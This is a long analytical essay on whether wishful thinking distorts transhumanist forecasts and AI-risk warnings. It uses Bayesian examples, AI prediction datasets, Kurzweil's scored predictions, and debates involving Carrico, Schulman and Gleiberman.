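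Claims about uploading and superintelligence have less support than the accepted structure of benzene but more than a message from a Ouija board, since their defenders have arguments but not proof. The wishes of the person making the claim therefore matter to the extent that we rely on that person's judgement.

### A worked example

If we initially give each of 1,000 claims a 10% chance of being true, we would expect about 100 of them to be true. A disinterested expert would assert a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.2. A wishful expert would be just as likely to assert a true claim, but would assert a false one with probability 0.8.

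| Expert | True claims asserted (of 100) | False claims asserted (of 900) | Chance that an asserted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90 | 180 | 90 in 270, or 33% |
| Wishful | 90 | 720 | 90 in 810, or 11% |

The disinterested expert's word more than triples the probability, whereas the wishful expert's word barely changes it. The probability would fall below 10% only if the expert asserted false claims more readily than true ones, like the gauge with the backwards float.

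The figures are invented, but the reasoning is general. By Bayes' theorem, an expert's assertion multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability that the expert would assert it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would assert it if it were false. That ratio is 4.5 for the disinterested expert (0.9 divided by 0.2) and only 1.125 for the wishful one (0.9 divided by 0.8). About thirteen independent wishful experts would therefore provide as much evidence as one disinterested expert. People who share a hope and read the same mailing list don't form their views independently, so even wide agreement within a movement may add very little evidence.

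Suppose the wishful expert publishes a calculation, and a disinterested expert checks it. The checker will approve it with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Approval raises the probability of the claim from 11% to 36%. Without the wishful expert's word, approval would have raised it to 33%. So the wishful expert's motive makes their word almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't weaken the check.

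Even when the arguments are public, a wish can still mislead us in one way. A reader replying to Boudry imagined a question on which a clever person could argue equally well for either side, but everyone who bothers to argue wants the same answer. Even if each argument looked good, together they should not persuade us. The remedy is to look for people who have tried to build the opposing case, as Jones has for uploading.

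A critic who calls an expert wishful is in effect claiming that the 0.2 should be 0.8, which also needs evidence. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a music contest, the man beside you insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion. But if he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, you can no longer assume that he is biased. Ballantyne concludes that before we call someone biased, we need to know that something tends to distort judgement and that it applies to this person, and we must know of nothing that counteracts it. Most critics of transhumanism have met the first two conditions better than the third.

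### The exchange on Carrico's blog

In October 2007 a commenter named "Utilitarian" posted a ten-point summary of Carrico's views on Carrico's blog, with a reply to each point. The eighth point was that people who expect a singularity are religious cultists, complete with superhuman beings and an escape from the flesh. Utilitarian granted that some basic motives were similar and that the comparison was evocative, but replied that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar motives too, and only antibiotics cure infections. Critics could also compare environmentalism, socialism or the animal welfare movement to religion in the same way. "Analysis of substance seems unavoidable," Utilitarian wrote, adding that the substance of the singularity idea was far more plausible than that of any religion.

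Another commenter replied that surface plausibility was not enough, and that truly impartial analysis from within the movement "is not happening, because of the cultism". The commenter quoted a definition of a cult as a group whose leader cannot be challenged and is considered infallible. Utilitarian answered that nobody could pick out a single guru from a list that included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and that these people substantially criticised one another's ideas.

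The rejoinder has some support from psychology, even if "cult" is the wrong word. Ballantyne reviews experiments on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias much more readily in others than in oneself. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases, and they may remember how hard they tried to be fair. People also overrate themselves in general. In one survey, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

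The other commenter gave what looks like an example. On a mailing list in 2002, the AI developer Ben Goertzel said that everyone's motives, including Yudkowsky's, are a mixture of altruistic and selfish. Yudkowsky replied, "Sorry, not mine," and explained that he had spent years clearing out emotions such as ego gratification. Goertzel pointed to the mind's immense capacity for self-delusion and suggested that Yudkowsky might enjoy being more altruistic than other people. Utilitarian, who broadly sided with Yudkowsky, counted Yudkowsky's claims to extreme ability, altruism and success in overcoming bias among his "most suspect".

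This episode supports both sides. Yudkowsky vouched for his own motives by introspection, which the research gives reason to distrust. But Goertzel challenged him on a list they both used, and a sympathiser later agreed with the challenge, so members of the community did question a leading figure. More recently, some effective altruists have turned debunking arguments on their own ideas. The EA Forum's *Debunking argument* page lists a March 2025 post in which Jim Buhler asks whether an evolutionary argument undermines longtermist thinking.

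Even if the rejoinder were completely right, it would only be a reason to have outsiders do the analysis. Utilitarian wanted that too, and offered to pay for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, modelled on surveys of climate scientists. The other commenter doubted that the really smart people would bother, much as mainstream philosophers had never bothered with Ayn Rand.

Utilitarian still thought that some "informative ad hominems" were important criticisms, such as pointing to Kurzweil's fear of death and the money he had made from his books. Utilitarian counted such motives as evidence of bias, and so as a reason to trust someone's word less. This is close to what the numerical example implies.

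Carrico declined to discuss whether superintelligence was feasible, or when it might arrive, until its advocates persuaded him that they knew what "intelligent" meant. That is a fair and substantive objection. But he also said there was close to zero chance that an AI would evolve from computer viruses or that people would deliberately build a superintelligent one, and he gave no argument for that estimate in his reply.

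### Can wishes explain fears?

People may believe in endless life because they want it, but hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. If the promises are wish-fulfilment, the warnings seem to need a different explanation.

Motives can lead people to believe unwelcome things. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls self-deception "straight" when people believe what they want to be true, for instance that their children aren't using illegal drugs, and "twisted" when they believe what they want to be false. An insecure, jealous husband may be convinced on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, although he doesn't want her to be. Bioethics Today's *Twisted Self-Deception* adds the example of a hypochondriac who sincerely believes she has an illness she doesn't want. Neither belief is an illusion in Freud's sense, because neither fulfils a wish. To explain fear of AI as twisted self-deception,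 a critic would have to identify an influence that produces it, as insecurity produces the husband's belief.

Critics usually answer that apocalypse and salvation come together, as they do in the Book of Revelation, and that the believer has a heroic part. If superintelligence will either destroy the world or redeem it, the few people who understand this are among the most important who have ever lived. They can enjoy that importance without wanting the danger to be real. Carrico suggested in the 2007 discussion that all fears and fantasies about technology are connected with fears and fantasies about agency, which range from impotence to omnipotence. In his view, people who calculate the odds of what he called a "Robot God" are often thinking indirectly about their own power or helplessness in a rapidly changing world.

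One anecdote from the same discussion fits this account well. A commenter recalled that a man in Singularity Institute circles had reproached himself in 2004 for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas", when he was trying to write an AI program. Nobody on the mailing list seemed to find the remark outrageous. The man was confessing guilt, but he was also crediting himself with enormous skill as a programmer. However, the commenter told the story from memory and declined to look up the original post. When pressed, Utilitarian agreed that the chance of an amateur doing this was approaching zero.

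The heroic story has serious weaknesses as a general explanation. People who give true warnings also have heroic roles. A virologist who predicts a pandemic or an astronomer who searches for asteroids heading for Earth may feel very important and still be right. If the flattering role is about as common among people who warn of real dangers as among people who warn of imaginary ones, we can learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular danger is real.

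The story also fits some believers better than others. According to Utilitarian, many people concerned about AI came from work on global poverty, ethics or climate change, and many gave money to the Singularity Institute and similar groups, some of them anonymously and without glory. A critic can answer that a private sense of importance is reward enough. MIRI began with a plan to build the AI that would save the world, and now wants everyone to stop. It seems to have given up the leading role, though a critic can answer that preventing the disaster is also a hero's role.

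Each of these answers is possible, but the more outcomes the explanation can accommodate, the less support it gets from any of them. If a wish to be important could lead people to publicise their warnings or hide their generosity, and to build AI or oppose it, we can't infer the wish from what they do. A better test would look at people who have no interest in uploading or endless life. If they find the same dangers credible after reading the same arguments, a hope of salvation can't be what convinces them.

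### The sceptics' motives

People who dismiss the warnings have wishes too. Psychologists use the term "status quo bias" for an undue preference for the way things are, and it is comforting to think that one's job, skills and children's prospects won't change much. Someone who, like Carrico, wants attention to go to present injustices also has a reason to hope that talk of superintelligence is empty.

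The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, surveyed these motives along with the sceptics' arguments. He thought AI researchers and technology executives had an obvious conflict of interest, since their salaries, reputations and share options depended on unobstructed development. He compared them with the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He added optimism bias, which leads people to underestimate their own risk of harm, and confirmation bias, which leads them to read new information as support for their existing views. He also quoted the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth, because it is hard to feel effective if a computer will soon surpass you. Some people might reject the idea for that reason even if it were true.

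The arithmetic works the same way for sceptics. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real. A disinterested expert has a 90% chance of dismissing it if it is imaginary and a 20% chance if it is real, so the expert's dismissal lowers the chance that the danger is real to about 2%. A wishful sceptic is just as likely to dismiss an imaginary danger but has an 80% chance of dismissing a real one, so the sceptic's dismissal lowers the chance only to about 9%. An executive's assurance that AI is safe is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger.

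Yampolskiy doesn't always respect that limit. He calls some opponents "deniers" and compares them with people who deny climate change, although climate scientists have measured the warming and nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. He partly concedes this, and reserves "denial" mainly for people who reject the risks of existing systems. He also comes close to disqualifying his critics before he hears them. He classes psychologists and web developers as "non-experts", and most AI researchers as "wrong experts" because they don't specialise in safety. He lists the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried as a biased objection, but a survey could settle whether it is true, whatever the motives of the person who makes it.

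In his defence, Yampolskiy says that the sceptics are very smart, ethical people, and he goes on to answer their arguments. Some sceptics think superintelligence is too far off to worry about, for example, and he replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop. He had also read much abuse from the other side, including "crypto-religious", "paranoid" and "nerd Apocalypse". Lewis had predicted that each side would use Bulverism as a weapon and that this would discredit reason itself.

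Transhumanists have also explained away fears by pointing to the motives behind them. Aaron Saenz, a writer for the website Singularity Hub, said he was not worried about a robot apocalypse because the villains in films like *The Terminator* were "just modern human worries wrapped up in a shiny metal shell". A conservative contributor to The New Atlantis replied that by the same reasoning Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which Saenz discussed more seriously, were really about American race relations. The contributor also noted that Saenz himself had described how armies were already building robots to kill, and argued that human worries would shape real machines as well as fictional ones, so it was not foolish to take those worries seriously. Saenz was calm because he believed that if AI proved to be a new Armageddon, "I think we'll be wise enough to walk away". The contributor found this wishful,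 and it is hard to disagree.

None of this shows that the two sides are equally biased. One may well have stronger motives or weaker safeguards, but people are bad at telling which. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed the American president's actions to self-interest more than supporters did. Other experiments found that people sometimes expect more bias from others than there is.

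Ballantyne compares the problem to that of a pilot at high altitude. Lack of oxygen impairs her judgement, but her reasoning still seems sound to her, so she can't find out by thinking harder whether she is affected. She needs an instrument that the altitude doesn't affect, such as an oxygen detector. For people who make claims about the future, the nearest equivalent is a dated prediction that someone else can score.

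## Whether the forecasts follow the wishes

Dated predictions offer a way to test the wish-fulfilment critique without knowing the forecasters' motives. If people expect a technology because they hope it will save them, the dates they give should depend on how long they have left to live.

### The Maes-Garreau claim

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that colleagues who wanted to upload their minds also expected to live long enough to do it. She looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and compared the date each person gave with the year that person would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who described her work in a book, the years matched in every case. Maes presented the result in a talk in Austria in 1993, but she didn't write it up or keep the data.

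Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned this observation into a law in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay on his blog The Technium. The name also refers to the journalist Joel Garreau, who had suggested that people tend to expect all sorts of plausible technologies within their own lifetimes. In Kelly's wording, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. A stronger version says that forecasters place the great breakthrough just before their own expected death.

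Kelly's data give little support to either version. He charted all the predictions of the singularity he could find, and only about half put it within the forecaster's lifetime, even assuming he lived to 100, which few people do. A commenter who recognised some of the names on the chart also complained that the dates beside them were misleading.

The weak version is hard to distinguish from ordinary optimism, because a 25-year-old who expects something within fifty years satisfies it whatever the reason. The strong version is easier to test. If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both expect to die at 80, and both expect AI to arrive just in time, the younger will predict it in fifty years and the older in twenty. Across many forecasters, older people should therefore predict shorter waits, and the predicted date should fall close to the expected year of death at every age.

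### What the collected predictions show

The best-known test came from inside the community that the critics accuse. Stuart Armstrong worked at FHI and Kaj Sotala at MIRI, whose researchers had found 257 predictions about AI in the literature since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

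For 55 of the predictions, the two researchers could also estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of that date, before or after. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each forecaster's expected death, about 17% would have fallen in the same ten-year window. In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the research group AI Impacts later analysed a revised version of the data and found a correlation of -0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. The strong version requires a correlation close to -1, and zero would mean no relationship.

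AI Impacts suggested that part of the claim might still hold. Uploading would directly rescue people from death and human-level AI wouldn't, so the wish might distort predictions about uploading much more. That is possible, though nobody can check it against Maes's data, which are lost. But in Kelly's account, Maes's colleagues thought the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to work out uploading immediately. People who believed that would have expected rescue as soon as AI arrived, so their predictions about AI should also have followed their ages.

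Wishes could also lead people who expect AI to be good for society to expect it sooner. AI Impacts proposed checking for this pattern, and a recent survey allows a crude version of the check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 58% of the experts and 42% of the public. The superforecasters also expected the fastest progress, predicting that AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037.

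The more hopeful groups here also expect earlier dates, as the wish-fulfilment theory predicts. But there are only three groups, and the public probably also knows less about what AI can already do. Comparing individuals with similar knowledge would be a much better test.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another folk theory, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. A forecaster who predicts AI in twenty years can work on something that seems urgent and will probably retire before anyone can prove the forecast wrong. In their data, 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

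Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The researchers had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Brooks, Kurzweil and Moravec each counted as an expert in one place and a non-expert in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, most groups still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but their predictions no longer looked alike.

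| Group | Median date for human-level AI (predictions since 2000) | Share of predictions 10–25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% |

The medians come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people, and the researchers in the first row were trying to build it. Futurists and AGI researchers expected AGI to arrive decades sooner than the other groups did, which looks like wishful thinking.

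The AGI researchers' early dates could also come from selection. Grace (2015) points out in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, so the field would be full of early dates even if all its members were reasonable. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Or the researchers may have seen the progress before others did. Grace tried to use the shapes of the groups' curves to tell these explanations apart, but couldn't. The table's bottom two rows, for futurists and others, are also very weak evidence because they cover only twelve people in total.

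We don't need any of these explanations to account for poor forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on expert judgement, which finds that experts do well only when they get quick feedback. Somebody who predicts when a machine that has never existed will be built gets no feedback for decades, so we would expect them to do badly even if they didn't care what the answer was.

Superforecasters are closer to the disinterested judges that the wish-fulfilment theory calls for, and their forecasts have moved towards those of the enthusiasts. In a 2022 survey described in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it by 2047. Together, these answers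 imply a chance of roughly 40% by that year. The size of the change is uncertain because the two surveys defined AGI differently and asked different people. Still, the sudden improvement in AI is a much more likely reason for the change than a longing for immortality.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has made more predictions with specific dates than any other transhumanist, and many are old enough to score for accuracy. But almost everyone who has scored them had some connection with him or with a community that argues about him.

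In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009, taken from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers often repeat. One of these admirers is the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him. When IEEE Spectrum published *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the university was charging $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technologies.

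Armstrong organised a larger assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil*, in 2013. He divided the same book's predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and a Reddit futurology forum. Nine people scored statements on a five-point scale from true to false, as did a second group of volunteers recruited through a site called Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers.

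| Scorer | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

The programmer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited as proof of the 86% figure, and found that 7% were accurate.

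It's hard to know what a good score would be. Guessing wouldn't get half of these predictions right, because many were quite specific, and Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But some predictions were nearly certain to come true, such as one that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Scorers also have to decide how late an event can happen before the prediction counts as false. One reader thought it unfair to mark Kurzweil down for predicting cheap solar power two or three years too early.

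Luu also scored other people's predictions, which allows a rough comparison. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, but the software engineer Steve Yegge got 50%. Luu thinks the better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the futurists applied a few big ideas to everything. Kurzweil's big idea is that technological progress accelerates exponentially, and he applied it to computer chips, economic growth and death. Much of his error could therefore come from a bad method rather than fear of dying.

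Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing are the best evidence that his personal wishes shape his predictions. They concern "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to our remaining lives for every year that passes. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year every year and would add more than a year "within ten years". Luu points out that life expectancy was rising by only about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from countries catching up by preventing early deaths, which is weak evidence of how long anyone can live.

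By 2016, the date had moved from 2011 to 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, quotes him still giving 2029 at a Texas festival in 2024, for people who were "diligent". Asked whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years, he answered, "Absolutely." His book of the same year gave 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). In October 2025 he told an audience at MIT that it would be "roughly 2032", according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*.

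Luu wrote that Kurzweil pushes his predicted date back by more than a year per year. That was true from 2001 to 2016, when the date moved back 18 years. It has moved only three years in the decade since, so he is now committed to a forecast we can soon check.

Kurzweil was born in 1948, and every one of these dates fell within a plausible lifespan for him. He has several times revised the forecast that might save his life, but since 1999 he has kept to his prediction that AI would match human intelligence by 2029 (Jefferson Public Radio, 2025). For critics, this is the best available case of forecasts that seem to follow the wishes. One man's record can't confirm a general law, though, and his AI date may be unchanged only because it hasn't come yet.

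### The promises in late 2026

Carrico put superintelligence, uploading, endless life and enhancement together as parts of one fantasy. They have since fared very differently.

Uploading is still remote, although biologists have gone well beyond the worm that Jones mentioned. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 another group, MICrONS, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with about half a billion connections. But a human brain has more than half a million times as many neurons as a fly's and takes up more than a million cubic millimetres, and all these maps come from dead tissue.

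One result from the fly is mildly encouraging for uploaders. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a computer model with very simple artificial neurons, and it correctly predicted which real neurons take part in certain kinds of feeding and grooming. Identifying the circuits for these reflexes took much less detail than the molecular level that Jones had argued a true simulation would need. The model is still far from reproducing everything a fly does, and nobody knows how much detail a person's memories would need.

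Life extension research has reached modest human trials. In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences announced that regulators had cleared a first trial of partial reprogramming, a gene therapy meant to return old cells to a more youthful state. The trial is a small safety study in people with optic nerve diseases. If the therapy works, it might preserve or restore some sight, but that wouldn't show whether it helps people live longer. In *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, Gefen (2026) describes scientists as intrigued by Kurzweil's latest forecast but "far from convinced".

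Brain implants work, but not yet for the purpose transhumanists had in mind. Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its device in a person for the first time in January 2024, and the recipient used it to move a cursor by thought. In June 2025 researchers at the University of California, Davis, described an implant that turned the attempted speech of a man with a paralysing disease into a synthetic voice almost instantly. These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, whereas Bostrom hoped for implants that would make healthy people cleverer. Kurzweil, in his MIT lecture, still expected molecule-sized robots to enter our brains through the capillaries in the 2030s and connect them to the internet. That would require the kind of nanotechnology that has made the least progress.

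AI has come much further. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. In METR's original data, released in March 2025, the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour (METR, 2026).

METR revised the test in January 2026, adding tasks that take people longer and removing flawed ones. The revised figures show growth of roughly tenfold a year since 2024. The tasks mostly involve software, and the long ones are hard to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. But no plausible error in the estimates could account for all of that growth.

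Even forecasters who take AI seriously have recently been too cautious. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

AI and uploading depend on different engineering, so the success or failure of one is no reason to expect the same of the other. Advanced AI may well speed up research, but it can't determine what a treatment does to an 80-year-old after ten years without either waiting ten years or using a model of the body that nobody has yet built. This is a reason to doubt the argument, made by Maes's colleagues, that advanced AI will soon solve the remaining problems.

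### Which of Carrico's judgements survive

Carrico wrote in 2013 that champions of AI who expected it soon had "always only failed". The failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data support this as a description of the past, but it was a poor guide to the next thirteen years.

Carrico's comparison of faster chips with a growing pile of sand has also aged badly, because extra computing power has helped make AI far more capable. The comparison isn't strictly refuted, since nobody has announced a superintelligence, and Carrico was right that Moore's law alone guaranteed nothing. Armstrong and Sotala made the same complaint about forecasters who predicted AI from chip speeds without showing that no new ideas were needed.

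Carrico also thought that AI's advocates had a reductive idea of intelligence that left out intuition, the body and social life. That may be a sound criticism of their philosophy, but engineers didn't have to settle it before building systems that complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours. In 2007 he put the chance of anyone deliberately building a superintelligent AI at close to zero, which now looks indefensible. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

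This weakens Carrico's political objection that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from practical matters such as network security and access to healthcare. The objection was powerful when AI could do very little, but AI now does a good deal of skilled work, so deciding how to govern it is also a practical matter.

His arguments about distribution don't depend on AI failing, and some are stronger if it succeeds. He insists that nobody can call a change an "enhancement" without saying whom it benefits, what it sacrifices and which values it serves. Intensive coaching, for example, may raise a child's exam results but leave less room for critical thought. He borrows from C. S. Lewis the point that humanity's so-called power over nature is a power that some people have and may or may not share. He also assumes that the machines work when he argues that automation made industry more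 productive but that, without strong unions or progressive taxes, the gains went mostly to the rich.

In his best example, Carrico complained that American senators wanted to raise the retirement age because futurists had told them that everyone was living much longer, although working people's life expectancy was rising far less than the senators supposed. A government that had based its pensions on Kurzweil's 2001 forecast would have counted on life expectancy rising by more than a year every year from 2011. That mistake would have harmed people who died before they could retire.

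## The charge that warnings are made to gain credibility

A government that trusted Kurzweil's forecasts could have harmed pensioners without anyone meaning to. Much of the credibility charge also concerns effects that could occur without anyone intending them. Critics who make the charge disagree about whom the warnings impress. The warnings might reassure transhumanists themselves, win over academics, excite investors, or persuade governments to hand over authority. We would expect each of these mechanisms to have different observable effects.

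### Cover for carrying on

The New Atlantis published the bluntest version of this charge on its Futurisms blog, in a post called "The Disinformation Campaign of Transhumanist 'Caution'". Ari Schulman almost certainly wrote it. First Things' *The Future of Human Nature* (2009) lists three writers for the new blog: Schulman, Charles Rubin and Adam Keiper. In a follow-up, the post's writer mentioned "Adam" and "Charlie" as colleagues and said he had studied computer science. He also discussed a web feed from early March, so he can't have written the post before the spring of 2010.

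The quarrel started when Schulman joked about the hacking of Michael Anissimov's website in a post on transhumanists' technical failures. Anissimov commented that he always stressed that technology fails, and that only transhumanism drew attention to technologies whose failure could mean extinction. Schulman retorted that only transhumanism advocated those technologies so gleefully in the first place. Anissimov also published a post called "Security is Paramount", which warned that new technologies would create minds that made Hitler and Stalin look like amateurs.

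Schulman complained that such warnings changed nothing, and that Anissimov never considered that the whole project might be a mistake. Anissimov had cheered a proposal to deliberately warm the globe, and he deleted the post only after learning that warming might release trapped methane and run out of control. Schulman's other example was the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, who had asked how an uploaded mind could consent to its own creation. She answered that an ethics committee could consent for it, and she expected "mindclones" to be so enticing that any ethical dilemma would be resolved.

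Schulman then extended the complaint to all the self-described responsible transhumanists, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil. They "function as a sort of disinformation campaign", he wrote in The New Atlantis, and he explained how:

1. Some transhumanists publish work on the dangers and ethics of the technologies they want.
2. The work is shallow, but other transhumanists can point to it.
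3. When a critic calls the project reckless, they reply that somebody is already dealing with the risks.
4. With their consciences eased, they go back to looking forward to the technology.

If Schulman is right, enthusiasts will often cite the cautious writers but rarely follow their advice, and the cautious writers will recommend committees and further study but hardly ever tell anyone to give up a technology. Anissimov and Rothblatt fit this description fairly well, but Schulman names Bostrom and Yudkowsky without examining anything they wrote. The global warming story also counts partly against Schulman, since Anissimov withdrew the idea when somebody gave him a specific reason to.

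The dispute continued when Anissimov reported that his server was still infected. He admitted that he knew nothing about computer viruses, and joked that The New Atlantis would treat this as evidence that a singularity would never happen. Schulman replied in The New Atlantis that he had never argued this, and that he thought many transhumanist predictions at least theoretically possible. He found it laughable to think that anyone could guarantee the behaviour of highly complex software, let alone its "friendliness", when people couldn't even keep malware off a blog. Anissimov deleted a reader's comment that criticised the joke, later the joke itself, and finally the whole post.

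Schulman thought the warnings understated the danger. He believed that choosing to bring about a singularity would be "a pretty bad" decision, so anyone who uses his argument to show that fears about AI are empty contradicts his view.

One reader of the original post asked whether the alternative was to write nothing about ethics. The reader argued that the technologies would arrive anyway and that imperfect rules based on shaky arguments were more likely to lead to a good outcome than no rules. The reader also thought it unfair to call a project unfathomable and then blame ethicists for failing to fathom it.

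This is a good reply if people would develop the technologies at the same rate without the ethicists, but Schulman denied that they would. He quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". Suppose ten groups plan a dangerous experiment, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the expected number of disasters is one. Ethicists then write rules that cut each group's risk to 8%. If the rules reassure five more groups into trying the experiment, the expected number rises to 1.2. If they reassure only two more, it falls to 0.96. Neither Schulman nor the reader had any evidence about how many people the cautious writers reassure.

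### Respectability

Carrico worried that even hostile attention could make transhumanism respectable. After *Existenz* published the issue containing his essay, a commenter, apparently the biologist Athena Andreadis, complained that Max More and Natasha Vita-More had written two of the articles and that no practising scientist had contributed. Carrico replied that scientists could certainly demolish transhumanist claims, but that by doing so they would treat the claims as worthy of scientific attention. Out of professional courtesy, he said, a scientist might call an idea implausible but add that it raises important issues or is useful as a thought experiment, and believers could take encouragement from that. The commenter largely agreed but thought somebody still had to debunk such claims for the general public, and Carrico accepted that.

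His worry weakens the credibility charge, because if a refutation raises a movement's standing just as an endorsement does, a rise in standing is no evidence that the movement planned it. Carrico's own essay would have contributed to such a rise. He admitted in Amor Mundi's *The Funhouse Mirror Has Two Faces* (2013) that he gave transhumanists more attention than they deserved, because their extremity made the absurdity of more common attitudes easier to see. In the exchange about *Existenz* he also mentioned more useful evidence, such as overlapping memberships, shared sources of funding and inflated citations, all of which researchers could count.

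Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper she wrote as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives the fullest history of transhumanists' search for respectability. She argues that they made their programme acceptable by presenting it as humanitarian work, and that stressing safety did more for it than promising benefits. Her account goes roughly as follows:

1. By the late 1990s, the Extropians' libertarian politics and boundless optimism had become a liability for transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously.
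2. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed.
3. Some transhumanists began to describe their technologies as charity. Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than anything else, and the Singularity Institute asked donors where else a small gift would do more good. But they were still openly promoting the technologies, so critics could still accuse them of naive optimism.
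4. Others, above all Bostrom, emphasised the risk of extinction. They admitted the dangers before critics could raise them, while continuing to support development.
5. The debate moved from whether anyone should build such technologies to how to build them safely.
6. Effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with one's money and career, then took this agenda into philanthropy and government.

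Gleiberman calls the fourth step "inoculation", a term she takes from the communications scholar Vincent Mosco. Like a vaccine, a small dose of criticism protects the idea against a larger dose. She also quotes Roland Barthes, who thought that pointing out something's drawbacks could be a way of exalting it.

If her account is right, we would expect transhumanists to have talked more about danger when they most needed outsiders' approval, and to have used academic forms such as journals, institutes and careful definitions. We would also expect them to have talked less in public about their original aims without giving them up, and money raised for safety to have often paid for the technologies themselves.

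Hughes's advice is her best evidence that somebody planned the change. But his call for safe, effective and fairly distributed technologies sounds like a call for the kind of rules governments already apply to medicines, and extinction isn't part of it. Drexler and Bostrom had also written about catastrophe before 2002, so they can't have got the idea from Hughes. At most, his document shows that one prominent transhumanist thought concern for safety would be politically useful.

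Gleiberman's evidence about money is more concrete. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which set off a race to build larger models. The foundation also gave nearly $3 million to a group at MIT that maps brains, work she describes as the first step towards digital minds. The roboticist Pieter Abbeel shared a grant of about $1.1 million for AI safety and co-founded a company that makes robots to pick goods in warehouses.

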